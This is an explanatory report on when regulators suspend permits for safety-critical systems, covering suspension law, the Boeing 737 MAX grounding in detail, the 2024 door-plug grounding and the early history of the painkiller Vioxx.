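# When regulators suspend permits for autonomous and safety-critical systems

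## What it means to suspend permission to operate

Many systems that can injure or kill people need government permission before they can be used. Airliners, medicines and nuclear reactors have needed it for decades, and driverless taxis now need it in some places. The authority that granted permission can also withdraw it if signs of danger appear once the system is in use. A *suspension* is an order that withdraws permission temporarily and leaves open the possibility of restoring it. It is a blunt measure because people lose the use of something that was lawful the day before, often before anyone knows what went wrong.

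Regulators seldom suspend permission to operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has taken only two actions against makers of self-driving cars since it began licensing them, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also rarely used its suspension power, according to *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

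### Permits and the ways of taking them back

The form of the permission differs by industry. An aviation authority issues a *type certificate* for an aircraft design, which covers every airplane built to it. A medicine needs a *marketing approval*. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars companies from shipping a new drug across state lines without one in effect. A reactor runs under an *operating licence*. California has a *testing permit* and a *deployment permit* for driverless cars, and a company needs the deployment permit before it can charge for rides. The current rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require most applicants for deployment to have driven 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads. They must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that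 the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, went through a pause, a suspension and a revocation in the US. In May 2025 US health agencies recommended a pause in its use for people aged 60 and over. On 6 August the FDA lifted the pause and approved a label with stronger warnings. On 22 August it suspended the licence because the vaccine appeared to be causing an illness like the one it was meant to prevent. The FDA (2025) cited reports that included 21 hospitalizations and three deaths, and attributed one death directly to the vaccine. The licence ended with a *revocation*, which terminates a permission so that the operator must apply again. The FDA's *IXCHIQ* page lists a letter of "voluntary revocation" dated 29 January 2026.

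Suspension is easily confused with revocation, even in official documents. The California Assembly briefing describes the DMV as revoking the robotaxi company Cruise's permit in 2023, but the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced a suspension with steps towards reinstatement. The legal difference is also small, because California's current rules let the DMV lift even a revocation once the company has dealt with the fault.

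In aviation, an authority's order that an aircraft type may not fly is usually called a *grounding*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. In a *voluntary pause*, an operator stops without a binding order, though often under pressure. After a UPS cargo jet crashed in Louisville in November 2025, UPS and FedEx paused their MD-11 freighter flights late on a Friday, and the FAA grounded the aircraft the next day (FreightWaves, *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*).

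A *withdrawal* removes a product from the market, either by its maker's choice or by order. The FDA needed two and a half years to force Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, off the market, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. A *recall* is a duty to fix or take back products already in use. A drug recall usually covers a few faulty batches, a distinction the FDA's *CDER 2007 Update* draws. A software recall is often an update. When a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider in 2021, investigators traced the crash to small rounding errors that had shut down the driving system. The federal road-safety regulator accepted corrected code as the remedy for all three recalled cars.

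An *operational restriction* forbids part of an operation and leaves the rest running. In 2023 the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying but limited the use of its anti-icing system in dry air, because an overheated engine housing could break up and strike a window. The FAA judged the risk serious enough to skip public comment and give airlines 15 days to comply, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Warns of Safety Hazard from Overheating Engine Housing on Boeing Max* (2023). In November 2025 the FAA (2025) used the same emergency power that had grounded the MAX to order fewer flights at busy airports while air traffic control services were reduced. Until April 2026, the only formal choices California's DMV had were to suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also cut a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a human in the car.

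### Acting first and hearing the operator later

Taking back a permit is ordinarily slow by design. California's DMV gives 30 days' written notice, and a company that requests a hearing within ten days gets one before the order takes effect. Under the *Orders* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear licence holder has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing. Morgan Lewis points out that a drug maker may keep selling its drug during withdrawal proceedings.

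The diabetes drug phenformin shows how many people could die during that delay. It sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May 1977, with hearings to start in October. Its drug bureau estimated that 0.25 to 4 of every 1,000 users developed the condition each year and 0.125 to 2 died, which came to 4 to 60 deaths a month across all users. The ordinary procedure could take another six to twelve months. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, who oversaw the FDA, estimated 10 to 700 deaths during that wait, though the monthly figures would give 24 to 720. On 25 July he suspended the approvals, the first use of a power that the drug statute reserves for an "imminent hazard to the public health".

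Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that the hazard could not be imminent because much of the data had long been available. In *Memorandum and Order*, federal judge Corcoran disagreed. He adopted a reading under which a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely during the time the ordinary procedure would realistically take. A slow ordinary procedure therefore makes an emergency one easier to justify. An emergency suspension can also allow time and exceptions. Corcoran accepted the 90 days that the Secretary had allowed for ending general sales, and an exception for the few patients whose benefit outweighed the risk.

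Other regulators have similar powers, with different limits. In an air-safety emergency the FAA may issue orders "with or without notice", but the U.S. Code requires it to begin a proceeding immediately afterward. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may make an order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it, or if a violation was wilful. California's DMV can skip the 30 days if there is an imminent hazard or if a company has misrepresented safety information. For drugs, under U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as amended, only the Secretary or an acting Secretary may suspend an approval, and neither may delegate the decision. Vaccines come under a separate statute, and the head of the FDA's vaccine center made the Ixchiq decision. He acted one day after the maker had failed to offer to stop distribution. According to Morgan Lewis, such speed gives the agency bargaining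 power, since a company that expects a suspension has reason to stop voluntarily.

In the United States, these powers are limited by due process, the constitutional rule that government may not take liberty or property without a fair procedure. A licence can count as property. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing if it had probable cause, and that a testing official's word was enough at that stage. But New York law set no date for the later hearing and allowed another 30 days for a decision. The trainer could easily have served the whole penalty before anyone ruled on it, so the Court found his suspension unconstitutional.

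In *Mackey v. Montrym*, decided the same year, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld immediate license suspension for drivers who refuse a breath test. It weighed the driver's stake, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of more procedure. It added that due process does not require error-free decisions. The precedent fits complex technology imperfectly because the Court relied on the fact that a police officer can witness a refusal. Whether a fleet of cars or an aircraft design is unsafe is a contested engineering judgment, so the risk of error is larger, though more people are also in danger.

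The later hearing varies by regulator. In California, a company has five days to request one after an immediate suspension, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force meanwhile. The California Code of Regulations' *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit* set the same periods when Cruise lost its permits, and required the company to show why the suspension should not continue. Nuclear licensees have somewhat stronger formal rights. They can ask a presiding officer to cancel an order's immediate effect by arguing that it rests on mere suspicion or error, and the Commission's staff must then persuade the officer that the evidence is adequate. But the officer may not pause the order while deciding, and a ruling for the licensee has no effect until the Commission acts. For the 737 MAX, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company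 Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) gave anyone with a substantial interest 60 days to petition a federal appeals court.

### The two errors

A regulator that must decide before it has all the facts might stop a safe system or leave a dangerous one running.

A needless suspension first harms the operator, which loses revenue and sometimes goes out of business. It also harms customers, who may have few alternatives. Ixchiq, for example, was one of only two chikungunya vaccines on the US market. Needlessly suspending autonomous vehicles might even lead to deaths, if the cars are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 Americans die in collisions each year, and according to the California Assembly briefing, the technology could reduce collisions significantly. Later vindication does not undo all of this harm. In *Mackey*, the Court conceded that the state cannot fully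 compensate a driver for the hardship of a mistaken suspension.

The other mistake, leaving an unsafe system in operation, harms passengers, patients and bystanders. Many don't know they are exposed, and some, like a pedestrian near a robotaxi, never agreed to the risk. They also tend to be absent from the proceedings, where the operator has lawyers and can point to a definite loss. The phenformin case was unusual because patients had interests on both sides. Six were in court asking to keep their drug, while those who might die were known only through an estimate of 10 to 700 people. The harm to patients who would lose the drug gave Corcoran "the greatest concern" of all the injuries alleged, but he held that the possible deaths outweighed it.

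The harm from a mistaken decision depends partly on the regulator's powers and procedures. A prompt hearing shortens a needless suspension. Restricting operations instead of suspending them reduces the disruption if the regulator is wrong, but leaves some of the danger in place. A regulator that can't impose restrictions has to choose between stopping everything and relying on the company's cooperation.

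### What the regulator can know

Which of the two errors a regulator makes depends heavily on what it knows about the system's safety, and the operator usually knows more. This gap is called *information asymmetry*. Until April 2026, California did not require companies with a deployment permit to send crash reports to the DMV, though the department received crash data anyway. It had no reports on driverless cars that stalled in traffic and had to be retrieved. According to the California Assembly briefing, it knew of those incidents only through social media and the news.

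Regulators rely mainly on reports from operators. In California, autonomous vehicle companies must now file quarterly figures on stalled cars, system failures and miles driven, and the DMV can demand the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Inspectors can check some of what operators report, most thoroughly when they work on site, as they do at American nuclear plants. Accident investigators can also provide physical evidence. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on the basis of satellite tracking data and findings from wreckage.

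Regulators can also get evidence they lack from other agencies. California's DMV may immediately suspend the affected cars when the federal road-safety regulator has an open recall on their driving system. In the phenformin case, Norway and Canada had already ended sales, and reports of harm had come from four other countries. Independent data from hospitals and published studies also mattered in that case, and a consumer group had petitioned for the suspension. Whistleblowers can reveal problems that reporting forms don't cover, but a regulator cannot count on having one.

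Several of these channels still depend on the company. A California police officer who stops a driverless car for a traffic violation leaves a notice in the vehicle, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked it as urgent. The manufacturer also owns the sensor records. Because of this dependence, a regulator that cannot trust the operator's account loses much of its ability to judge the danger, which is why misrepresentation is by itself a ground for immediate suspension in California.

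### Five questions and three intervals

Five questions make it possible to compare a vaccine with an airliner or a chatbot:

1. What was the *trigger*, the event or evidence that the regulator gave as its reason for acting?
2. How fast did the action come?
3. Who held the decisive information?
4. How much did the order stop?
5. What allowed the system to return?

A regulator's speed needs more than one measure, because a regulator can react quickly to a disaster after ignoring months of warnings. The *warning interval* runs from the first serious sign of danger to the action, the *trigger interval* from the triggering event to the action, and the *return interval* from the action to the resumption of operation. Operation can resume later than the order ends. The FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) lifted the order against the 737 MAX, but operators had to meet the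 requirements for its return before they could fly it again.

The dates are sometimes a matter of judgment. The FDA's timeline of the Ixchiq safety signal starts on 15 April 2025, which gives a warning interval of 129 days if that first entry counts as a serious sign. The trigger interval has no clear starting point, since the FDA relied on an accumulation of reports and had lifted its recommended pause only 16 days before the suspension. The one day between the maker's failure to offer a halt and the order measures how long the FDA waited for cooperation, not the trigger interval. The return interval has no end date because the licence was revoked.

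Some stopping orders apply to systems that never had a permit. Examples include the chatbots that various countries have blocked since 2023 and Anthropic's AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on which the United States issued an order in June 2026. In these cases, the government stops something that the law allowed by default. It must rely on authority outside a licensing law, and it starts without the test results and safety case that a permit application would have supplied.

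## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020

Aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two of the airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people aboard. The FAA issued its order three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first, later than most of its counterparts abroad. The fullest account of what the FAA and Boeing knew between the first crash and the order is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and they blamed both Boeing and the FAA.

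The MAX was the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous generation to be able to switch to it without simulator training, because that would make the airplane cheaper for airlines to adopt. The FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate, and it first carried passengers that May.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

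An airplane's *angle of attack* is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle gets too steep, the wings stall and lose lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the airplane handled at steep angles. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX feel like its predecessor to a pilot. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail that pitches the airplane up or down, without any command from the crew.

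In Boeing's original design, MCAS worked only at high speeds, in conditions that airline flights rarely encounter, and could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at those speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

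The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them. The same sequence occurred in both crashes:

1. After takeoff, the left sensor sent the flight computer an angle that was far too high.
2. The pilots retracted the flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. MCAS could operate only with the flaps up.
3. The false reading met the software's condition for an approaching stall, and nothing in the software checked it against the other sensor.
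4. MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down.
5. The pilots tried to raise the nose, but the reading stayed false, so MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

The pilots could stop the cycle with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. If they didn't, the stabilizer's repeated movements could leave the airplane in an unrecoverable dive. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

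Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, its refueling tanker for the US Air Force. That version took data from at least two sensors. It could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and with less force, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew survived the same fault on the same airplane. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor, and MCAS activated on the next flight. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognized the problem and told the crew to use the stabilizer trim cutout switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the pilots who flew the airplane the next morning could not learn from the log that the switches had worked.

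### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

In November 2012, about six years before the first fatal crash, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds. Boeing recorded the slow response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing this information with the FAA.

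Boeing argued that no specific rule had required it to share the test result. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, said he had learned of the test only in 2020 but had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the grounding, said the agency had known of this kind of failure and that pilots trained for it. Neither answer addresses the problem that the FAA knew safety depended on pilots reacting in time but didn't know that a professional test pilot had failed to do so.

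Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe it as an addition to an older system, the Speed Trim System, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact", according to an internal email. On 30 March 2016, the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the MAX's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

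Some Boeing engineers had noticed weaknesses in MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another employee asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. That same month, an engineer reported that a test pilot had trouble with repeated MCAS activations. A colleague replied that he did not think this was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is what happened in both crashes.

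The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most airplanes. Boeing's engineers found the fault in 2017, soon after deliveries began, but the FAA learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, though it might have led mechanics and pilots to the bad sensor.

### Delegated certification

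Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer determine on its behalf whether parts of a new airliner's design meet the rules. The FAA has limited staff and these employees know the design well, but they are paid by a company that has deadlines to meet. By November 2016, four months before the MAX was approved, the FAA had delegated 79 of the airplane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

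The FAA at first kept control of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but also delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. Boeing's staff therefore had final authority over both documents within months of a redesign that the FAA did not fully understand.

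The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, later concluded that the FAA had known of MCAS, but only in fragments that reached separate groups. The panel believed that if the agency's specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal examination of an unusual feature. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. None of the MAX's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS.

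Delegation explains only part of this failure. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA approved the plan to present MCAS as part of an older system, but the engineer who asked about a single failed sensor in 2015 was also one of these representatives. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own experts. They accepted a MAX design that left the rudder cable exposed to fragments from a disintegrating engine, although at least 18 FAA officials recommended against it. Changing how much the FAA delegated would not have changed that decision unless managers also listened to their specialists.

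Delegation also made the FAA's job harder after the first crash, because the agency had to judge quickly whether the MAX was safe and Boeing had much of the detailed knowledge.

### From the first crash to the second

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, with 189 people aboard. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to operators, on 7 November. The directive reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer. Dickson later told Congress that the FAA had decided by then that MCAS would need a design change.

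Boeing expected to make that change quickly. On 27 November its officials met representatives of the American Airlines pilots' union, who were angry that nobody had told them about MCAS. One Boeing official described it as "a little bit of software" and said a fix might take about six weeks. He also rejected the idea that a single failure could bring the airplane down, because he counted a trained pilot as part of the system.

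The FAA's engineers meanwhile estimated the danger with a standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). They prepared the analysis on 3 December, and a review board in Seattle considered it on 11 December. They forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing left MCAS unchanged for the fleet's lifetime, even with the emergency directive in force. That is about one crash every two years. The forecast depended on several assumptions:

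- The fleet would number 4,800 airplanes, with a life of about 30 years.
- One pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation.
- Each crash would kill everyone aboard, and five people on the ground for every hundred in the airplane.

The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so it chose to accept only the risk of a crash before then, not the lifetime total. Its figures allow a rough estimate of that risk. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 airplanes over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 airplane-years. Some 400 airplanes flying for seven months add up to about 230 airplane-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix was a little over 2%, and the expected number of deaths was about five. The estimated death toll from phenformin was much higher when the government suspended that drug.

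But the assumption that one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly had little support. Of the two crews known by then to have faced a false activation, one had crashed and the other had survived with help from a third pilot. If one crew in ten failed to respond correctly, the expected deaths before July would rise to nearly 50, and if half failed, to more than 200. Boeing's simulator result would have given the FAA another reason to doubt the assumption, but the FAA did not know about it.

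The FAA received other warnings that winter. On 17 December Boeing briefed it on how MCAS had been developed and certified. Boeing's engineers had recognized that a sensor could send false data but left this out of an important failure analysis. They had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, and they had not updated the hazard assessment for the more powerful version of MCAS. Boeing nonetheless concluded that it had broken no rules. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing reached the same conclusion in a draft review dated 8 February 2019. Compliance was weak evidence that the airplane was safe to fly, because the rules had allowed the dangerous design.

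On 14 February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two leading members of the House committee, and FAA officials described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Boeing was still arguing that pilots needed almost no new training, and proposed the lightest kind, which consists of reading written material. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal and scheduled simulator tests for 13 March, but warned that Boeing was proceeding at its own risk. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX airplanes in the five months after the Lion Air crash, bringing the world fleet to 387.

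### Three days in March

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, with 157 people aboard. The next day the FAA told other aviation authorities that the MAX could keep flying. It acknowledged that others were comparing the crash with Lion Air's, but said it had received no data from which to draw conclusions.

By 12 March, China, Britain, France, Germany and six other countries had grounded the MAX without waiting for that data. Airlines in several more countries had also grounded it. The European Union's aviation regulator acted before the FAA too, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that a review of the MAX's record had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. He added that no foreign authority had given the FAA data that would justify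 one.

Canada grounded the airplane on 13 March, a few hours before the United States. Its government cited satellite tracking data that showed possible but unproven similarities between the two crashes, as WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reported. By then about 40 other countries had barred the MAX 8.

Two pieces of evidence changed the FAA's decision, and Boeing presented both to Bahrami in an urgent call that morning. Investigators did not yet have the Ethiopian airplane's flight recorder data, but newly refined satellite data let Boeing compare the airplane's track with that of the Lion Air flight, and the two showed similar maneuvers. Investigators had also found a flap actuator, the device that moves a flap, in the wreckage in the retracted position, so the flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Bahrami told the House committee that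 he thanked Boeing, walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet".

The FAA announced the grounding at 3 p.m. Its order covered the MAX 8 and the larger MAX 9, and applied to US airlines everywhere and to all operators in US territory. Airplanes already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for testing, repair or storage. Only 74 of the world's 387 MAX airplanes belonged to US airlines, but Boeing recommended that the global fleet stop flying. It still maintained that the airplane was safe.

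In the order, the FAA found similarities between the crashes that warranted more investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause". It did not say that MCAS had caused either one. That is a low standard of proof, and the FAA had arguably met much of it before the call. It already knew that the software could cause a crash and needed a redesign, and another nearly new MAX had just crashed minutes after takeoff.

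### The argument over waiting

FAA officials defended the delay. Dickson called the FAA a "data-driven organization", and the agency wanted evidence connecting the crashes before it acted. Bahrami also argued that cockpit design has always relied on pilots to handle certain failures. The FAA had reminded pilots of the right procedure, and Boeing was working on a permanent fix. Nobody knew on 10 March why the Ethiopian airplane, which had no known technical faults, had crashed. A regulator that grounds a type without knowing the cause may struggle to say what would make it safe again.

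The House committee answered that the FAA already had the data it needed. The agency's engineers had forecast more crashes, and the agency had decided months earlier that MCAS needed a new design. Dickson testified in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it assessed the risk. But he later wrote to the committee that the agency had known, after that crash, that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. The committee concluded that the FAA and Boeing had gambled with the public's safety. It could not determine which senior officials had seen the TARAM analysis, and Bahrami said he did not know its details.

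The FAA's decision in December was less reckless than the committee's figure of 15 future crashes makes it look, because officials did not plan to let the MAX fly unchanged for 30 years. Their mistake was to accept a reassuring assumption about pilots when the only two crews to have faced the fault had handled it badly. They also had options short of a full grounding, such as requiring simulator training on MCAS or stopping deliveries until Boeing had fixed it.

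The decision to keep waiting after 10 March is harder to defend. Under the FAA's estimate, another MCAS crash within months was very unlikely. A second MAX crash so soon, in a similar phase of flight, was a reason to distrust that estimate even before anyone had examined the wreckage. The foreign regulators acted on roughly that reasoning with less information than the FAA had, and they turned out to be right.

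No MAX crashed during the three days of waiting in March, but the earlier decision to let the airplane fly while Boeing worked on the software led to 157 deaths.

### The conditions for return

Boeing's fix was expected to take six weeks but took two years. The grounding gave regulators time to look beyond MCAS, and the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues that they found had contributed to the crashes. Boeing changed MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors. It also submitted new software that runs both of the airplane's flight control computers at the same time, and the FAA did not finish testing how that design behaved in failures until August 2020.

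The FAA also tested the assumption about pilots that had failed. In December 2019, crews from four airlines took part in tests of workload and human behavior. FAA and Boeing pilots flew the certification tests in the week of 29 June 2020. That September, pilots with varied experience tried out the proposed training for a board of the FAA and the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities, and Dickson flew the airplane for two hours on 30 September. A separate panel of experts, none of whom had worked on the original certification, reviewed Boeing's changes. Boeing put the total at more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for 'Horrific Culmination' of Failures* (2020).

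The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. Airlines still had to modify each airplane and train their pilots before they could carry passengers, and the FAA had to approve each US airline's training program. Instead of delegating the task, the agency would again use its own inspectors to check each MAX built since the grounding individually before issuing it a certificate to fly.

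Canada and the European Union made their own decisions and allowed the MAX to return in January 2021. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, almost four years after they had stopped. Before the crashes, foreign authorities had largely relied on the FAA's judgment of American airplanes. Their delay in following the FAA suggests that a regulator that hesitates can lose some of that trust.

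### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. The charge concerned what Boeing had told its regulator, not whether the airplane was unsafe. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government postpones a case and drops it if the company meets the terms. The agreement included $500 million for the victims' families.

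In May 2024 the government said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud (Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal in December. The families' lawyer, writing in Reason (2026), noted that the court had found the deal contrary to the public interest.

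The Justice Department then gave up on a conviction. In May 2025 it signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing, promising to drop the charge in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. The judge dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. Some of the families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had misled them about the agreement and that the dismissal was against the public interest. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a panel of the Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected the claim that prosecutors had misled the families and held that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

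By September 2026, a second victims' fund of $444.5 million was about to begin payments, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026). Each victim's estate is entitled to an equal share, about $1.28 million. The government can revive the charge only if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

### The door plug, January 2024

The FAA grounded part of the MAX fleet again in 2024, this time without waiting for data from a second accident. On 5 January, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 airplanes the next day. Nobody died in the blowout, but passengers later sued over physical and emotional injuries, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*.

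The order covered only MAX 9s with the same kind of plug, so most of the MAX fleet kept flying. On 24 January, the FAA approved a procedure for inspecting and repairing the airplanes, and Alaska Airlines began flying them again two days later. The first airplanes returned to service after 20 days, compared with more than 20 months in 2019 and 2020.

The FAA's experience with the first grounding may have made it quicker to act, but the problem was also much easier to handle. The hole in the side of the airplane was visible, and the crew had survived and could describe what happened. Mechanics could check the other plugs and fix any that were loose. In 2019 the fault was in software on every MAX, so inspecting individual airplanes could not have separated the safe ones from the dangerous ones.

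## The painkiller Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

On 30 September 2004 Merck stopped selling its painkiller Vioxx worldwide because a trial had found that the drug roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems. About two million patients were taking it, according to the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). No regulator had ordered the withdrawal, and the FDA heard of the decision only two days before the public.

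Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) as a safer alternative to painkillers like ibuprofen and naproxen. Those drugs block two forms of an enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed Vioxx to block only COX-2, and the FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review.

In theory, Vioxx could harm the heart because it blocked COX-2 but not COX-1. COX-2 helps the body make a substance that widens blood vessels and stops blood cells called platelets from clumping, and COX-1 helps make one that does the opposite, so blocking only COX-2 could favor clots. *Vioxx's History and the Need for Better Procedures and Better Testing* (Gilhooley, 2007) cites testimony that Merck's scientists knew of evidence for this by April 1998. Before approval, the FDA's medical reviewer wrote that the available data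 could not settle the question.

### Why individual reports could not reveal the harm

A doctor who saw lactic acidosis in a patient on phenformin had reason to suspect the drug, because the condition is rare. Heart attacks, by contrast, are common among the older people who take arthritis drugs. If a drug doubles the rate of heart attacks, half of those among its users would have happened anyway, and doctors can't tell which half from the patients themselves. They can detect the harm only by comparing the users' rate with that of similar people who don't take the drug.

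Comparing heart attack rates between patients taking Vioxx and a control group requires many patients. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) found a median of 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years in the control groups of Vioxx trials. In a one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group, a doubling would mean about three heart attacks instead of one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 5,000 people had taken Vioxx in trials before its approval, but Gilhooley notes that fewer than 800 had taken the usual doses for a year or more.

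Health records cover more people, but those who take a drug may already differ in health from those who don't. Records also take time to accumulate. In British data, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* found a statistically significant increase in risk only in the drug's third year on the market. The estimated increase was about the same in the second year (48%) as in the third (46%), but by the third year there were enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation.

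### VIGOR and the naproxen dispute

Merck wanted to prove that Vioxx was easier on the stomach and say so on the label, according to its briefing for an FDA panel, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001). In 1999 it enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis in a trial called VIGOR. Half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and half took naproxen. The median follow-up was nine months.

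Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, under the title *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. Patients taking Vioxx had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 for those taking naproxen. But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients.

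The VIGOR paper presented the difference in heart attacks as a reduction among naproxen patients, and Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. This was reasonable because naproxen, like aspirin, makes platelets less likely to clump, and the investigators had allowed for such an effect when they designed the trial. But the trial could not test the idea because it had no placebo group. Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the FDA's Office of New Drugs, explained that patients without pain relief would have suffered and left the trial.

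But the difference was too large for this explanation. The full count, which came out later, was 20 heart attacks with Vioxx and four with naproxen, or 7.4 and 1.5 per 1,000 patient-years. Naproxen alone could account for a fivefold difference only if it prevented 80% of heart attacks. Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies and found a reduction of about 14%, and the studies Merck had funded tended to show larger effects. Ten of the 11 appeared in 2002 or later, however, so Merck's explanation was harder to refute in 2000.

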